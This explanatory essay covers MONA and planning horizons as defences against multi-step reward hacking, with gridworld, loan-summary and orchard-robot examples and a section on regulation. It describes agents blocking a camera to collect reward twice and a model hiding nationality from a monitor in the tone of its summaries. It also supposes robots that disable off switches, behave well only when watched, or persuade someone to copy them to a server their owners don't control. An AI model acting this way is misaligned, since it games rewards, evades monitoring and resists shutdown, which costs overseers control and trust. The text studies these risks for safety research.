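The Camera Dropbox environment directly tests how the horizon affects cheating. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects this. If the agent first blocks the camera with a second box, it can push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to block the camera. When blocking required more boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon without learning to cheat, but designers of real systems won't usually know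 how many steps a cheat takes.

Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the main contrast from the published data. Heath also tried replacing the overseer's perfect judgement with learned approval. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating, and the approval was the difference between their estimates.

| Training | Cheats | Does the task as intended |
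|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence for safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Longer training might make the agent more useful or bring the cheating back. Most of the learned-approval results also come from single runs.

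### Approval can restore the long horizon

Farquhar and colleagues found that how an overseer calculates approval can undo MONA's protection. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The model being trained again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the fixed copy responded to that tone. The training horizon was still one step, but the approval now depended on the outcome of the next step.

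Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval from safer to riskier. In one of the safest, overseers judge for themselves whether an action seems useful. Using a prediction market is riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without saying how the model will get it. In the riskiest, the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards every action that led to it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

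"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proves that if approval equals the best attainable value of the next state, an agent trained with MONA behaves exactly like an optimal far-sighted one. The paper presents this as evidence that the method need not reduce performance, but the result also shows how a short-sighted agent can behave dangerously. Suppose the owner's software calculates approval as the expected number of future apples, discounted at γ = 0.99. For the hand-picking robot, disabling the off switch then earns 49.7 more in approval and loses 10 apples, so the robot disables it even though its own γ is 0. A human overseer who disapproved of tampering with the switch would prevent this.

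### What a short horizon costs

MONA can't prevent harm that takes a single step. In the coding task, the model could write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can also earn high ratings immediately by agreeing with whatever its user believes. The length of a step matters too, because an agent that writes and runs an entire program in one step could carry out a long scheme within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

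A short horizon also removes some reasons for good behaviour. At γ = 0.9, the orchard robot leaves its off switch alone, but it also risks a fall by climbing and turns the unmarked valve without asking. A slightly longer horizon doesn't always help, because the best choice can flip more than once as the horizon grows. In an example by Farquhar and colleagues, agents that look one or three steps ahead end up with 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91.

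The main drawback of MONA is that agents won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because human overseers wouldn't have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised in 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought could do only limited harm. They expect MONA to matter more once people can no longer reliably detect reward hacking.

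Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, found that a shorter horizon can improve performance when an agent sees only part of its environment's state. Suppose the robot must permanently choose one of two rows of trees. Row A yields one more apple now, and the rows yield the same afterwards. The robot can't see which trees are diseased, and it wrongly estimates that row B will yield 0.1 more apples at every later step. This error adds 0.9 apples to row B's estimated discounted value at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99, so the robot correctly chooses A with the shorter horizon but chooses B with the longer one. Any safety benefit may be temporary, because the best planning horizon lengthens as the agent's estimates improve.

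Discounting a language model's reward by the length of its reasoning does little to limit how far ahead it plans, because the discount applies only to the time spent writing an answer, not to the consequences of following it. At γ = 0.9999 per token, a 200-token answer keeps 98% of its reward even if it recommends a plan that takes 20 years.

### Training that rewards the future by accident

Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 now and increases it by 1 at the next step. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, while one with γ above 0.5 should cooperate.

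A simple learning algorithm with γ = 0 learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5, so selection favoured cooperators even though each agent's learning algorithm gave no weight to future rewards.

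Cooperation is harmless here, but the same process can favour any behaviour with a delayed benefit. Suppose a company trains many orchard robots with γ = 0, and a few build carts by chance. Over a season of 100 steps, each builder harvests 196 apples and each of the others harvests 100. If the company copies the robots with the largest harvests, it selects for actions that increase future harvests. If disabling the off switch also led to larger harvests, the company would select for that too.

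Some algorithms can fail without any selection among agents. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, again with γ = 0. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly saw the reward for cooperating right after cooperating and the reward for defecting right after defecting. This made it overestimate the value of cooperating.

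They also simulated a news recommender that could make its predictions more accurate by changing its audience. Population-based training improved accuracy faster but also caused larger changes in users' interests. To prevent this, they moved each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent received the later benefits of its actions. This largely restored short-sighted behaviour in the simple tests but didn't work well for the news recommender.

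### The horizon of a trained system's goals

Even if training rewards only short-term results, the system may learn longer-term goals, because goals with different horizons can produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose a designer trains the orchard robot with γ = 0.9, and the only decision it faces in training is whether to build a cart. Building is optimal at every γ above 0.707, so a robot whose learned goal has γ = 0.999 would earn the same reward as one whose goal has γ = 0.9. They would behave differently only when they encountered an off switch, when the robot with γ = 0.9 would leave the switch alone and the robot with γ = 0.999 would give up 10 apples to disable it.

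More varied training can narrow the possibilities. If the robot also encounters the switch in training and learns to leave it alone, a goal of collecting apples is consistent with its behavior only if γ is between about 0.71 and 0.96. But the robot might instead have learned to leave the switch alone whenever the owner is watching, in which case designers can't infer its horizon from this behavior.

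MONA leaves a similar ambiguity. A robot trained to build a cart through its owner's approval may have learned to do what the owner approves of, or to harvest as many apples as possible over many years. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes a reason for training to produce multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee its absence. A model may bring goals or habits from earlier training, and training on single steps can still produce behavior that is coherent over many steps, as when a model trained only to predict the next word writes a coherent paragraph.

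Such habits can be strong. In one of their runs of the loan task, they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality openly. It still hid nationality in its tone, as it had when the monitor penalised open mentions. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model tend to avoid mentioning nationality at all. The reward in the final stage of training was therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

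*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small environments published in 2017, gives agents a visible reward and measures safety separately. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in these environments. Leading models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on the hidden safety measure. They had not been trained on these tasks, so a discount factor chosen for the tasks cannot explain the result. Training the models on the visible reward widened the gap between reward and safety.

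Neither experiment measures how far ahead the models' goals reach. A more direct test would offer a model a choice between a small result now and a larger one later, and vary the delay. If the model prefers 2 apples after 10 steps to 1 apple now, but prefers 1 apple now to 2 apples after 11 steps, its γ is between about 0.933 and 0.939. The test works only if the model cares about the results on offer and doesn't answer differently when it recognises a test.

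### Restricting long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes legal limits on agents that plan over long horizons far more effectively than people. If such an agent maximises a reward that people sometimes withhold, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it can. Cohen and colleagues argue that testing is unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building such agents, tightly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

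Far-sighted agents are hard to test because they may behave well until misbehaving becomes worthwhile, which is a good reason to act before they exist. But a regulator would need a way to recognise a long-term planner, and the discount factor used in training isn't enough. A developer could train with γ = 0 and still produce far-sighted behaviour through rewards based on approval, selection among many copies, or goals left over from earlier training.

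*Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes a criterion that would be easier to observe than the planning horizon: the actions a system takes on its own. However, the number of these actions doesn't show how far ahead the system plans. A cleaning robot with γ = 0 could take a million actions without supervision, while a far-sighted system might need only one email to persuade someone to copy it to a server its owners don't control.
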